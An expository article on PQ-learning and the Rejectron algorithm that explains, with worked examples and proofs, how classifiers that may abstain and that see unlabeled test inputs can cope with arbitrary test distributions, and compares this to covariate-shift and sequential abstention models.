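# PQ-learning and the Rejectron algorithm: learning with abstention under arbitrary test distributions

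## Learning when test inputs can come from anywhere

PQ-learning is a mathematical model of classification in which the training inputs come from one probability distribution, P, and the test inputs from another, Q, with no assumption about how the two are related. Because Q can be any distribution, the learner may decline to classify some inputs. Rejectron was the first algorithm shown to work in this model for a broad family of problems. Both belong to statistical learning theory, the study of how many examples a learner needs to make reliable predictions.

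### The standard setting

In binary classification, a fixed rule f, called the target, assigns each input x (such as an e-mail or a medical scan) its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner receives n training inputs drawn independently from the distribution P, together with their labels, and returns a classifier h. The error rate of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input x.

If f could be any rule, the training labels would carry no information about the label of any other input. The theory therefore fixes a class C of candidate rules in advance. The realizable assumption is that f belongs to C, so at least one rule in C makes no mistakes. This is a strong assumption because real labels contain errors, but it separates the problem of arbitrary test inputs from the problem of noise.

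As a running example, suppose the inputs are numbers and each rule in C labels the numbers in some interval, from a to b, as 1 and all others as 0. The usual measure of how rich a class is is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals shatter any two numbers because an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because no interval covers the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2.

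The standard learning procedure is an empirical risk minimizer (ERM), which returns a rule in C that makes the fewest errors on the training set. In the realizable case, the returned rule makes no training errors, and its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution can be bounded as follows. A rule whose true error rate exceeds ε agrees with f on all n training inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). If C held only N rules, the probability that any such rule fit the training set perfectly would be at most N·e^(−εn), which is small once ε is somewhat above (ln N)/n. Most interesting classes are infinite, but only their distinct labelings of a finite sample matter, and a class of VC dimension d produces at most about nᵈ of them. For example, intervals can label 1,000 points in only 500,501 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable ways. Replacing N with nᵈ gives an error rate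 of about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, though the full proof takes more care.

This is the basic result of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the error is small with high probability over the training sample. A finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for PAC learning, and ERM is always good enough (Montasser, 2023, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*).

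Suppose that f labels the numbers from 0.3 to 0.7 as 1, and that P is uniform between 0 and 1. After 1,000 examples, the smallest interval that contains all the positive ones will run from roughly 0.301 to 0.699. The learned rule is wrong on two slivers, each about 0.001 wide, so it mislabels about 0.2% of inputs from P, which is d/n. This error rate is low only because inputs from P rarely fall in the slivers.

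### What goes wrong when Q differs from P

Now suppose the test inputs come from a different distribution, Q, but the labeling rule f stays the same. This is called covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam detector trained on e-mails from some addresses and then used by someone who receives different mail. Whether f stays fixed depends on the application. Under US law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself, so the assumption is reasonable for detecting illegal images as long as the law doesn't change.

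*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PQ-learning, gives two reasons why learning with arbitrary test inputs is impossible in the ordinary sense. The first is that test inputs may lie so far from the training data that rules in C which agree on all of it disagree about them. For example, if every training input lies below 0.5 and has the label 0, an input at 0.9 could have either label. A million more examples from below 0.5 would not show which is correct, so a learner that has to answer can do no better than a coin flip.

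The other is repetition. Any learned classifier still makes some errors, and an adversary who finds one misclassified input can submit it again and again. In the interval example, an adversary who sends only numbers between 0.300 and 0.301 raises the error rate from 0.2% to 100%. These inputs are right next to ordinary ones, so their distance from the training data doesn't help detect them.

Both can happen without malice, for example with lung scans. If a system learned to flag abnormal scans from images taken before 2019, its training data included no cases of COVID-19. Some of the new scans may look unlike anything in that data; Fang and colleagues found noticeable signs of the disease in many scans. Others may each look normal and be suspicious only because many similar scans suddenly appear.

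Spammers who use explicit images for advertising and phishing keep altering them to get past detectors. In 2019, Yuan and colleagues studied these alterations and sorted them into seven major types. The alterations were obvious, such as a large colored rectangle laid over the picture.

### Why robustness to small changes does not help

That rectangle matters because most research on adversarial inputs assumes that the adversary makes small changes. Montasser states the usual model in general form. Each input x has a set U(x) of permitted perturbations, for instance all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than some small amount. The learner must minimize the robust risk, which is the probability that, for a random x from P, the classifier gets at least one perturbation in U(x) wrong. This covers an attacker who adds imperceptible noise to a photograph. But a spammer who doesn't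 mind customers seeing a rectangle along with the picture has no reason to stay inside U(x), and inputs that reflect a new disease may also fall outside it.

The perturbation theory cannot be extended to arbitrary test inputs by enlarging U(x) to the whole input space. The definition of robust risk counts h as wrong on a perturbation z whenever h(z) differs from the label of the *original* x, which makes sense only if z is still essentially the same object. If U(x) is the whole input space, every classifier that uses both labels has a robust risk of 1, including the correct one.

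### Why covariate-shift methods do not help either

Work on covariate shift usually assumes no adversary and restricts Q instead. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) describes the common assumption that some constant M satisfies Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every x. Each mistake is then at most M times as frequent under Q as under P, so the error rate is at most M times as high. With M = 10, the 0.2% error rate in the interval example becomes at most 2%. If Q is uniform from 0.300 to 0.301, M is 1,000 and the bound is 200%, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. If Q produces inputs that P never does, no finite M exists.

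A second family of results replaces the ratio with a distance between the distributions. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), these bounds have much the same form: the error on the test distribution is at most the error on the training distribution, plus the distance, plus a term for how well the best single rule in C does on both. In the realizable setting the last term is zero, because f belongs to C and makes no errors on either distribution. The distance term remains, and for the sliver it is close to its maximum.

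Ben-David and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the distance term in general, even if it uses unlabeled inputs from Q. Even when f is the same for P and Q and some rule in C does well on both, there are choices of P and Q such that, for every learner with samples of any size from each, some f gives an error rate of at least one half with probability at least one half. They also examined reweighting, a popular method that counts training examples more heavily where test inputs are common. It can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even though the training data of the two tasks look alike.

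Their simplest example also shows how much learning depends on the class C. The training inputs are odd multiples of some tiny number, all labeled 0, and the test inputs are even multiples, all labeled 1. This is formally covariate shift, since no input ever has two labels, and the two sets can be interleaved arbitrarily closely. Yet the training labels are useless for predicting the test labels. Only a rule that alternates thousands of times can fit both sets, and the realizable assumption with a small d excludes such rules.

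Goldwasser and colleagues cite a later hardness result as the barrier their model overcomes. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the input space grows. As *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) restates the bound, no algorithm solves the problem in the worst case if the labeled and unlabeled examples together number fewer than √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|) − 2, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of failure. With a trillion possible inputs and ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is about 894,000 examples.

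The bound holds even when M is only 2, although a factor of 2 in the error rate is harmless, because Ben-David and Urner assume a simple rule only for the test task. The training labels may follow a pattern that no small class captures. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* objects on similar grounds that the theorem does not cover problems that would be efficiently learnable without the shift, which are the problems PQ-learning addresses. The 2010 impossibility theorem is therefore a better argument for a new model, since the difficulty it identifies persists even when a single rule from a small class does well on both distributions.

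### Two older ideas

If a learner that answers on every input must sometimes fail, we can let it abstain on some. A classifier that can abstain is called a selective classifier, an idea that goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In the interval example, the learner predicts 1 between the outermost positive training examples, predicts 0 beyond the nearest negative ones on either side, and abstains in the two gaps. It then makes no errors under any Q and rejects only about 0.4% of inputs from P.

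Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan built a theory on this standard in 1988, requiring zero errors and few rejections. A learner that may never err can predict only where all the rules in C that fit its data agree. If the training sample contains no positive examples, the true interval could lie between any two neighboring training inputs, so the learner must abstain on everything except the numbers it has already seen. Jyrki Kivinen showed in 1990 that this standard requires exponentially many examples even for rectangles, and even when P and Q are the same uniform distribution.

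Later authors relaxed the demand, but mostly kept P equal to Q and used abstention for regions where the labels are noisy. The exception was online learning, where inputs arrive one at a time in any order, possibly chosen by an adversary, and the learner gets feedback after each. Even intervals can't be learned in this setting, because an adversary can keep choosing a number between the last known 0 and the last known 1, forcing a mistake or an abstention each time, indefinitely. Detecting and refusing hostile inputs has also proved difficult in practice. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten proposed detectors and got past all of them.

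The other idea is transductive learning, which Vapnik developed. A transductive learner receives the unlabeled test inputs along with the training data, and only has to do well on that particular batch. When P and Q are the same, the test inputs do not improve the learner's worst-case guarantees much, because they come from a distribution it has already sampled. They are far more informative when Q may differ from P, because a dense cluster of test inputs where training inputs are rare is evidence that the distribution has changed. Many applications process inputs in batches, and others can process them after the fact. For example, a site could run its image detector once a day and flag the images it rejects for inspection.

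By the 2010 theorem, a learner that must always answer fails even when it sees unlabeled inputs from Q. A learner that can abstain but doesn't see the test inputs also fails, even for intervals, as a later section explains. In a 2020 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser combined abstention with access to unlabeled test inputs. They called the combination "redaction", and gave the name PQ-learning to the version in which the learner must reject few inputs from P and make few errors on Q. By their account, no earlier guarantee for arbitrary P and Q existed, even for intervals on the line.

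## What PQ-learning promises and what it leaves open

A PQ-learner receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It returns an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer. Two probabilities measure the result: the chance that a new input from P falls outside S, and the chance that a new input from Q falls inside S and gets the wrong label.

- rej_P = Pr[x ∉ S], for x drawn from P
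- err_Q = Pr[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from Q

In the definition of Goldwasser and colleagues, a learner (ε, δ, n)-PQ-learns a class C if, for every P, every Q and every target f in C,

Pr[rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the draw of the two samples. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the classifier's rejection rate on P and error rate on Q must add up to at most 5% with probability at least 99%. A learner PQ-learns C, without further qualification, if it runs in polynomial time and meets this condition for every ε and δ once n exceeds some fixed polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Rejectron PQ-learns every class of finite VC dimension if it has access to an efficient ERM.

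A learner can make err_Q zero by rejecting everything, or rej_P zero by answering 0 on every input, but keeping both small at once is difficult. Kalai and Kanade require err_Q ≤ ε and rej_P ≤ ε separately, which differs from the original condition on the sum by at most a factor of two in ε. With ε = 5%, the interval learner that abstains in the two gaps comfortably meets both versions, provided that its training sample contains positive examples.

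### Why the definition counts rejections on P

A user who has to deal with inputs from Q would presumably rather have a bound on rej_Q, the share of test inputs that the learner rejects, but no learner can guarantee one. Kalai and Kanade give an example with four inputs, all points in the plane. Each rule in C labels one side of a line through the origin 1 and the other side 0. P is split evenly between a point u and its opposite, −u. Q is split evenly among u, −u, v and −v, where v is not on the line through u and −u.

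The label of u determines the label of −u, because the line always separates them. It doesn't determine the label of v, since turning the line a little can put v on either side while u stays on the same side. A learner that answers on v or −v therefore risks an error rate of at least 25% on Q. To avoid that risk, it must reject both, which together make up half of Q. It can still answer on u and −u, so its rejection rate on P is zero.

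The example suggests that a learner should be penalized for rejecting u and −u, whose labels the training data determines, but not for rejecting v and −v, whose labels it could not have known. A bound on rej_P penalizes only the first kind of rejection. Kalai and Kanade attribute part of the difficulty of earlier abstention models to their requirement that the learner reject few test inputs. Later models instead assign a fixed penalty to each abstention, or let the learner reject the whole test distribution, as in testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning).

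### What a low rejection rate on P implies for Q

A small rej_P still limits rej_Q when the two distributions have something in common. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds. The first uses the total variation distance between P and Q, written |P − Q|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no inputs in common. The bound is

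rej_Q ≤ rej_P + |P − Q|.

To prove it, we draw an input x from P and, with probability |P − Q|, change it to a new input x̃; otherwise x̃ = x. We can choose the changes so that x̃ has distribution Q, which is a standard fact about total variation distance. The result x̃ can fall outside S only if x did or if x was changed. These events have probabilities rej_P and |P − Q|, so x̃ falls outside S with probability at most rej_P + |P − Q|.

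In the four-point example the distance is one half, so the bound allows the learner to reject half of Q, which is what it has to do. When P = Q, the distance is zero and the two rejection rates are equal. When P and Q don't overlap, the bound is 1 and gives no information.

The second bound looks at inputs one by one. It uses the familiar condition Q(x) ≤ M·P(x), but M can be any number, and the bound covers only those inputs for which the inequality happens to hold:

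Pr[x ∉ S and Q(x) ≤ M·P(x)] ≤ M·rej_P, for x drawn from Q.

(Goldwasser and colleagues write Λ for this number, but they also use Λ for something else in Rejectron.) The proof starts from the left-hand side, which is the sum of Q(x) over all rejected inputs that satisfy the inequality. Each such Q(x) is at most M·P(x), so the sum is at most M times the sum of P(x) over all rejected inputs, which is M·rej_P.

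If rej_P is 0.1%, for example, then at most 1% of test inputs can be both rejected and no more than ten times as common under Q as under P. The bound necessarily weakens as M grows. In the interval example, M is 1,000 when the adversary sends only numbers from the misclassified sliver. Rejecting the whole sliver rejects 0.1% of P and 100% of Q, which matches the bound of 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%. The learner is right to reject all of these test inputs, since it would have misclassified every one.

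If rej_P is exactly zero, the second bound is zero for every M, so the learner answers on every test input that P could have produced, no matter how rare it was in training.

### The mushroom example

The two bounds can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and its training images show 100 species in equal proportions. The test images show ten species in equal proportions, nine from the training set and one new. To keep the arithmetic simple, Goldwasser and colleagues treat each species as a single input.

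The new species has probability 0.1 under Q and 0 under P. Each of the nine familiar species has probability 0.1 under Q and 0.01 under P. The total variation distance is the sum of these differences, 0.1 + 9 × 0.09 = 0.91. If a learner rejects nothing from P, the first bound guarantees only that it rejects at most 91% of the test images.

The second bound is much tighter. Each known species in the test images is ten times as common there as in training, so with M = 10 and rej_P = 0 the learner can reject none of them. It can reject only the new species, which makes up 10% of the test images. Most of the 0.91 distance comes from nine known species appearing more often, which alone is no reason to reject them.

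The example also shows that allowing a small rejection rate on P can raise the rejection rate on the test set by much more. If the learner may reject 1% of P, it can reject every image of one familiar species. If that species is among the nine in the test set, the learner rejects 20% of test images instead of 10%.

### The ideal set, and why no one can learn it

Someone who knew both P and Q could choose a good S directly. Fix ε, and accept exactly the inputs that are at most 1/ε times as common under Q as under P:

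S* = {x : Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε}.

Every rejected input then has P(x) < ε·Q(x). Summing this over the rejected inputs gives rej_P < ε, because their total probability under Q is at most 1. Every accepted input is at most 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P, so err_Q is at most 1/ε times h's error rate on P. If that error rate is ε², then err_Q ≤ ε and rej_P + err_Q ≤ 2ε.

If P and Q were known, an ordinary classifier that is wrong on 0.25% (ε²) of inputs from P would be enough to meet a target of ε = 5%. Standard PAC learning needs about d/ε² examples to reach that error rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Rejectron needs about the same number without knowing P or Q.

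S* also gives the tightest general bound on test rejections. Montasser includes the short proof in his thesis. S* rejects an input exactly when ε·Q(x) − P(x) is positive, so no other set of rejected inputs can have a larger total of ε·Q(x) − P(x). For any S, this means that

ε·rej_Q(S*) − rej_P(S*) ≥ ε·rej_Q(S) − rej_P(S).

If S rejects no more of P than S* does, rearranging gives rej_Q(S) ≤ rej_Q(S*). In the mushroom example with ε = 0.1, S* consists of the 100 known species and rejects 10% of the test images. Any other classifier that rejects nothing from P therefore rejects at most 10% of the test images.

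Estimating P and Q from the samples and then computing an approximate S* fails for a reason related to the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Among N equally likely values, repeats become common only after about √N draws. Two cases illustrate the problem. In the first, P and Q are both uniform over all N possible inputs. In the second, the inputs are split at random into two halves, and P is uniform over one half and Q over the other.

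With far fewer than √N samples, both situations will almost certainly produce a training set and a test set with no repeats and no examples in common. The learner then can't tell the two situations apart, even though S* accepts everything in the first and rejects all of Q in the second. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, N is 2⁷⁸⁴, so the learner would need on the order of 2³⁹² samples, or about 10¹¹⁸, to distinguish them.

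PQ-learning avoids this problem because it doesn't require the learner to find S*. That ideal set is defined without regard to the class C, and using it can mean rejecting far more inputs than necessary. Suppose the N inputs are evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and the target is an interval. Two random halves of the numbers are well mixed, so a rule learned from one half works about equally well on the other. Accepting everything is then correct in both situations, and the learner doesn't need to know which situation it is in. Kalai and Kanade note that some inputs from Q can't be clearly distinguished from P, and that the learner doesn't need to distinguish them all.

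### The error rate among accepted inputs

The error err_Q is the share of *all* test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong, so rejected inputs don't count as errors. The error rate among accepted inputs is err_Q/(1 − rej_Q), which can be much higher. For example, a learner with a guarantee of err_Q ≤ 2% could accept only 5% of inputs from Q and get 40% of those wrong, since 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

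The gap is small when P and Q overlap substantially. If their total variation distance is 0.3 and rej_P + err_Q is at most 2%, the learner accepts at least 68% of test inputs and is wrong on at most about 3% of those. The gap is large when Q is mostly new, and these are the cases that motivate the model.

A user can tell how serious the problem is. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the rejection rates on both P and Q can be estimated from spare unlabeled inputs. Dividing the guaranteed bound on err_Q by the observed acceptance rate on Q gives an upper bound on the error rate among accepted inputs. If the guaranteed bound is 2% and the acceptance rate is 5%, up to 40% of the answers may be wrong, and the user can decide to ignore them all. The user has to rely on the theorem to bound err_Q, because estimating it would require labels from Q, which the learner doesn't have.

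A bound on the error rate among accepted inputs, instead of on err_Q, seems too much to expect. Suppose 99.99% of Q is so unlike the training data that the learner rejects it, and the rest falls in a small region where h happens to be wrong. A batch of 1,000 test inputs will contain nothing from that region about nine times in ten. Unless the learner has some other reason to reject the region, it will then accept it, and every answer it gives on Q will be wrong, even though err_Q is only 0.01%.

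*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) follows the same convention, bounding the probability that a test input is both selected and misclassified. However, Goldwasser and colleagues plot the error rate among accepted inputs in their experiments, so the plotted values are not directly comparable with err_Q in the theorems.

### Several test distributions at once

Another gap, which is easier to close, is that the definition bounds err_Q and rej_P but not err_P, the error rate on ordinary inputs. A learner could in principle satisfy the definition for a Q far from P while making mistakes on P. Users may also face more than one test distribution, for example if a hospital network trains a model on lung scans from one site and uses it at nine others.

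Goldwasser and colleagues handle both with one construction. Suppose there are k test distributions, Q₁ to Q_k, and the learner has n unlabeled inputs from each, plus n extra unlabeled inputs from P. Define the blend

Q = (P + Q₁ + … + Q_k)/(k + 1).

Each draw from the blend Q takes an unused input from one of the k + 1 sources, chosen at random. Making n such draws gives a proper sample from Q, and no source can run out. An ordinary PQ-learner then runs on the labeled training data and this sample, with the target ε/(k + 1) instead of ε.

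With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner achieves rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε/(k + 1). Because the blend gives each source equal weight, (k + 1)·err_Q equals err_P + err_Q₁ + … + err_Q_k. Multiplying the inequality by k + 1 therefore gives

rej_P + err_P + err_Q₁ + … + err_Q_k ≤ ε.

A single set S now works for every site. The classifier also accepts and correctly labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from P, as an ordinary PAC learner would.

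The learner has to meet a stricter target on the blend, which is 0.5% with nine new hospitals and ε = 5%. The number of examples Rejectron requires grows roughly as 1/ε², so this takes about 100 times as many labeled scans as a single 5% guarantee. Even for k = 1, including P in the blend halves the target and roughly quadruples the data required.

### An adversary who knows the classifier

PQ-learning allows Q to depend on P, f and the learning algorithm, but not on the training sample, so Q can't depend on h either. This rules out the spammer who repeats a misclassified input, because finding one requires access to h, or at least to its outputs.

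Goldwasser and colleagues cover this case with a second model, which replaces the distribution Q with an arbitrary batch of inputs:

1. The learner receives n labeled training inputs from P and chooses h.
2. Nature draws a true test batch z of n inputs, also from P.
3. The adversary, who knows the training data, z, f, h and the learner's code, changes as many inputs in z as it likes, in any way it likes. The result is the batch x̃.
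4. The learner sees x̃ without labels and chooses S.

This adversary is called white-box because it can inspect h instead of only querying it. It has to choose the batch before the learner chooses S, but if the algorithm is deterministic, as Rejectron is, the adversary can work out which S any batch would produce and choose the batch accordingly.

Since Q no longer exists, the error and rejection rates are defined as fractions of a batch. The error rate err_x̃ is the fraction of the altered batch that the learner accepts and misclassifies. The rejection rate rej_z is the fraction of the *original* batch that lies outside S. The learner never sees the original inputs that the adversary replaced, but rej_z is still well defined because every possible input is either in S or outside it. The aim is to make err_x̃ + rej_z small.

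The person running the system probably cares most about the number of false rejections, meaning inputs that the adversary left alone but the learner rejected. An adversary might try to cause them by filling the batch with fakes that make genuine inputs look suspicious. A bound on rej_z limits this because each false rejection is an input in z that lies outside S. False rejections therefore make up at most a fraction rej_z of the batch.

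The same counting bounds the total rejection rate. Every rejected input is either one that the adversary changed or a false rejection, so the total rate is at most rej_z plus the fraction of the batch that the adversary changed. That fraction takes the place of the total variation distance here.

Suppose a spammer has replaced 400 e-mails in a batch of 1,000, and err_x̃ and rej_z are both at most 2%. However the spammer chose the 400, the learner rejects at most 20 of the 600 genuine e-mails and at most 420 e-mails overall, and it misclassifies at most 20 of the e-mails it accepts.

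The batch model allows a stronger adversary than the PQ model, which assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from a fixed Q. But the batch model's error bound covers only the given batch, while the PQ guarantee extends to future inputs from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues say the PQ analysis could be extended to a Q chosen with knowledge of h, although even writing down the probabilities becomes cumbersome. They use the same algorithm for both models and prove the batch result first because it is simpler.

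### What the promise leaves out

Both models assume that the labeling rule f is the same in training and in use. If it changes, the learner can't detect the change from unlabeled inputs. Suppose P and Q are identical but the law has redefined which images are illegal. Because rej_P is bounded, the learner will accept nearly all the test inputs, and it will mislabel nearly every image whose status has changed. Goldwasser and colleagues regard such problems as important but don't address them.

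PQ-learning also doesn't guarantee that rejections fall evenly on different groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this with an example from an anonymous reviewer. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training data consisted mostly of light-skinned ones. A PQ-learner trained on the same data might reject dark-skinned faces. Goldwasser and colleagues write that PQ-learning should not be used in such cases, since uneven rejections can be harmful too. They recommend collecting a more diverse training sample even if it costs more, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

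Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining can help an underrepresented group if the alternative is a harmful wrong answer, but they list several ways it can also hurt. It gives designers an excuse not to collect representative data. It can also withhold answers that would have been correct and single out people who would rather stay anonymous. They stress that "reject" is a technical term meaning that the classification may be unreliable, not that anything is wrong with the input.

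The definition allows a learner to reject one group far more often than others. Suppose a group supplies 1% of the inputs from P and 30% of those from Q, and the learner must achieve rej_P + err_Q ≤ 2%. Rejecting every member of the group adds only one percentage point to rej_P and nothing to err_Q, so the learner can do this even though it leaves 30% of the inputs from Q without an answer. Treating the group as a separate test distribution and blending it in, as with the hospitals, doesn't solve this. Blending bounds the learner's errors on the group, and a learner that rejects the whole group makes no errors on it.

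## Why the learner must see the test inputs

The interval learner that abstains in the two gaps beside its positive examples doesn't need to see the test inputs. But if every training label is 0, a learner this cautious must reject every gap between neighboring training inputs, and those gaps contain nearly all of P. Training sets with no positive examples do occur in practice, and Goldwasser and colleagues mention the case of detecting illegal images without having any to train on.

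The learner uses the test inputs to decide which gaps to reject. It picks a number k, rejects every gap that holds more than k test inputs, and predicts 0 everywhere else. The true interval lies inside a single gap, since otherwise it would contain a training input labeled 1. If the learner rejects that gap, it makes no errors. If it accepts the gap, it makes at most k errors, because at most k test inputs fall there.

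This rule rejects little of P. With n training inputs and n test inputs, fewer than n/k gaps hold more than k test inputs. The gap around any test input contains about 2/n of P on average, so the rejected gaps together contain at most about 2/k of P. With a million inputs of each kind and k = 1,000, the learner misclassifies at most 0.1% of the test batch and rejects at most about 0.2% of P on average. Without the test inputs, the learner would have to guess which thousand of the million gaps to reject.

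### Worked derivation: no learner succeeds without test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues state that intervals cannot be learned without unlabeled test inputs. A simpler class shows why. Suppose there are N possible inputs, with N much larger than n, and P is uniform over them. The class C contains the rule that labels everything 0 and, for each input, the rule that labels only that input 1. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two inputs 1. If Q equaled P, the problem would be trivial, because the all-0 rule would be wrong on at most one input in N.

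Now choose the test distribution and the target at random:

1. Draw an input x* uniformly from the N inputs, and let Q produce x* every time.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, f labels x* 1 and everything else 0. On tails, f labels everything 0.

The learner receives n labeled inputs from P and must choose h and S without seeing anything from Q. The probability that x* is among the training inputs is at most n/N. If x* is not among them, every training label is 0 regardless of the coin flip.

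Let h and S be what the learner returns when all its training labels are 0, and suppose that this S rejects at most a fraction ε of P. Because x* is a uniformly random input and S was chosen without any information about it, x* falls in S with probability at least 1 − ε. Therefore

Pr[x* ∈ S and x* is not in the training sample] ≥ 1 − ε − n/N.

When this happens, the learner answers on x*, and its answer is wrong with probability one half because the coin is fair. Since Q produces nothing but x*, a wrong answer there makes err_Q equal to 1. Hence

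E[err_Q] ≥ (1 − ε − n/N)/2.

With a million possible inputs, 1,000 training examples and ε = 5%, the expected error is at least 47%. This is an average over the random choices, so for every learner some x* and f give an error at least this high. More training data doesn't help, because N can be increased as well. Rejecting more doesn't help either, because each extra percentage point of rejection on P lowers the bound on err_Q by only half a point. The expected sum of the two therefore never falls much below one half.

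A learner that sees the test batch receives n copies of x*. It can reject x* and answer 0 on everything else, which makes err_Q zero and costs 1/N of P. (How many test inputs a learner needs in general is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

The same bound holds for intervals. If the N inputs are numbers on a line, a short enough interval can cover any one of them alone, or none, so the intervals include every rule in C. The other intervals only give the adversary more targets to choose from.

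### One repeated error is enough

Many abstention methods choose S from the training data alone, for example by rejecting inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low. A more robust method may leave fewer accepted inputs that h gets wrong, but an adversary can repeat any one that remains and make err_Q equal to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that these methods fail on repeated errors "no matter how robust" they are. In their experiments, SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain, failed in this way.

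A method that fixes S in advance therefore has to be right on every input it accepts. For some classes, it can do this while rejecting little of P. Suppose each rule in C assigns 1 to all numbers above some cutoff and 0 to all others. The learner can reject the gap between the largest training input labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1. It then makes no errors under any Q and rejects about 2/n of P.

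*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes which classes allow this. It depends on the class's star number. This is the largest s for which there are inputs x₁ to x_s and rules h₀ to h_s in the class such that, among these inputs, each h_i with i ≥ 1 differs from h₀ only on x_i. Cutoff rules have a star number of 2. Hanneke proved in 2016 that, given enough data, a learner that never errs can keep its abstention rate close to zero under every P only if the star number is finite.

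The star number of intervals is infinite, because h₀ can label all N numbers 0 while each h_i labels just one of them 1. It is also infinite for halfspaces in the plane, which label one side of a line 1, because when the inputs lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The derivation above works for every class with an infinite star number, with h₀ in place of the all-zero rule. So blind learning is impossible for most classes of interest, even though it works for cutoffs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that one way around this for halfspaces is to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees any test input.

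### When inputs arrive one at a time

Goel and colleagues object that in many applications it is unrealistic to have the whole test set in advance. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar sign has to decide immediately whether to hand control to the driver.

Some systems can't wait for a batch of test inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that rejections are useful even when they come late. A site that runs an image detector once a day can still block offensive images that got through. A hospital may discover after some weeks that a group of scans is unusual, and recognizing a new disease is valuable even in hindsight.

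Because the PQ guarantee extends to future inputs from Q, a learner that has computed S from one batch can classify later inputs as they arrive, provided that Q stays the same. This works well for a new disease that keeps producing similar scans. It is less useful against a spammer who studies the current classifier and switches to a new image every morning, because the daily run would detect the repetition only after users had seen the images. It doesn't help the car if the sign is the first of its kind.

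### Feedback instead of a test batch

Online learners handle inputs one at a time, but they usually rely on seeing the correct label after each answer. In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner may say "I don't know" but may never be wrong, and an adversary can choose every input. For the class in the derivation, a KWIK learner has to say "I don't know" to every new input until it sees the label 1, which can take N rounds. A learner that is allowed one mistake never has to say "I don't know", because it can answer 0 until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies f exactly.

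*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies a model that ranges from KWIK, which allows no mistakes, to Nick Littlestone's older mistake-bound model, which allows no "I don't know" answers. The paper gives a general but inefficient algorithm for finite classes that minimizes the number of "I don't know" answers for a given number of mistakes. The learner still can't learn intervals on the real line, because every abstention counts against it.

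Goel and colleagues changed how the learner is scored. In their model, each of T rounds presents either a clean input drawn from P or one injected by an adversary, who can inject as many as it likes. The learner isn't told which kind it has received. It predicts or abstains, and then sees the correct label. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on clean inputs.

This makes intervals learnable. Goel and colleagues give a rule for unions of intervals. For a single interval, the learner looks at the nearest earlier input on each side of the new one, counting a missing neighbor as a 0. If both have the same label, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. The learner can be wrong only when the new input lies in the interval and no earlier one did. This happens at most once, because the learner then sees the correct label and learns where the interval is.

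False abstentions are also rare. The learner abstains on a clean input only if that input is closer to one end of the interval than every earlier input on the same side of that end. At most four of the first n clean inputs can be closest in this sense. Because clean inputs arrive in random order, the latest is one of these with probability at most 4/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 60 expected false abstentions, however many inputs the adversary injects.

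Label feedback replaces the test batch. An adversary who repeats a misclassified input causes one error instead of thousands, because the learner sees the correct label after the first mistake.

### What knowing P adds

Unlike a PQ-learner, the sequential learner still has no training sample known to come from P, because any of its past inputs may have been injected. For general classes, Goel and colleagues therefore assumed at first that the learner knows P. Their algorithm makes about d² log T mistakes and at most 6d false abstentions on average. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed their conjecture that the number of mistakes could be made proportional to d.

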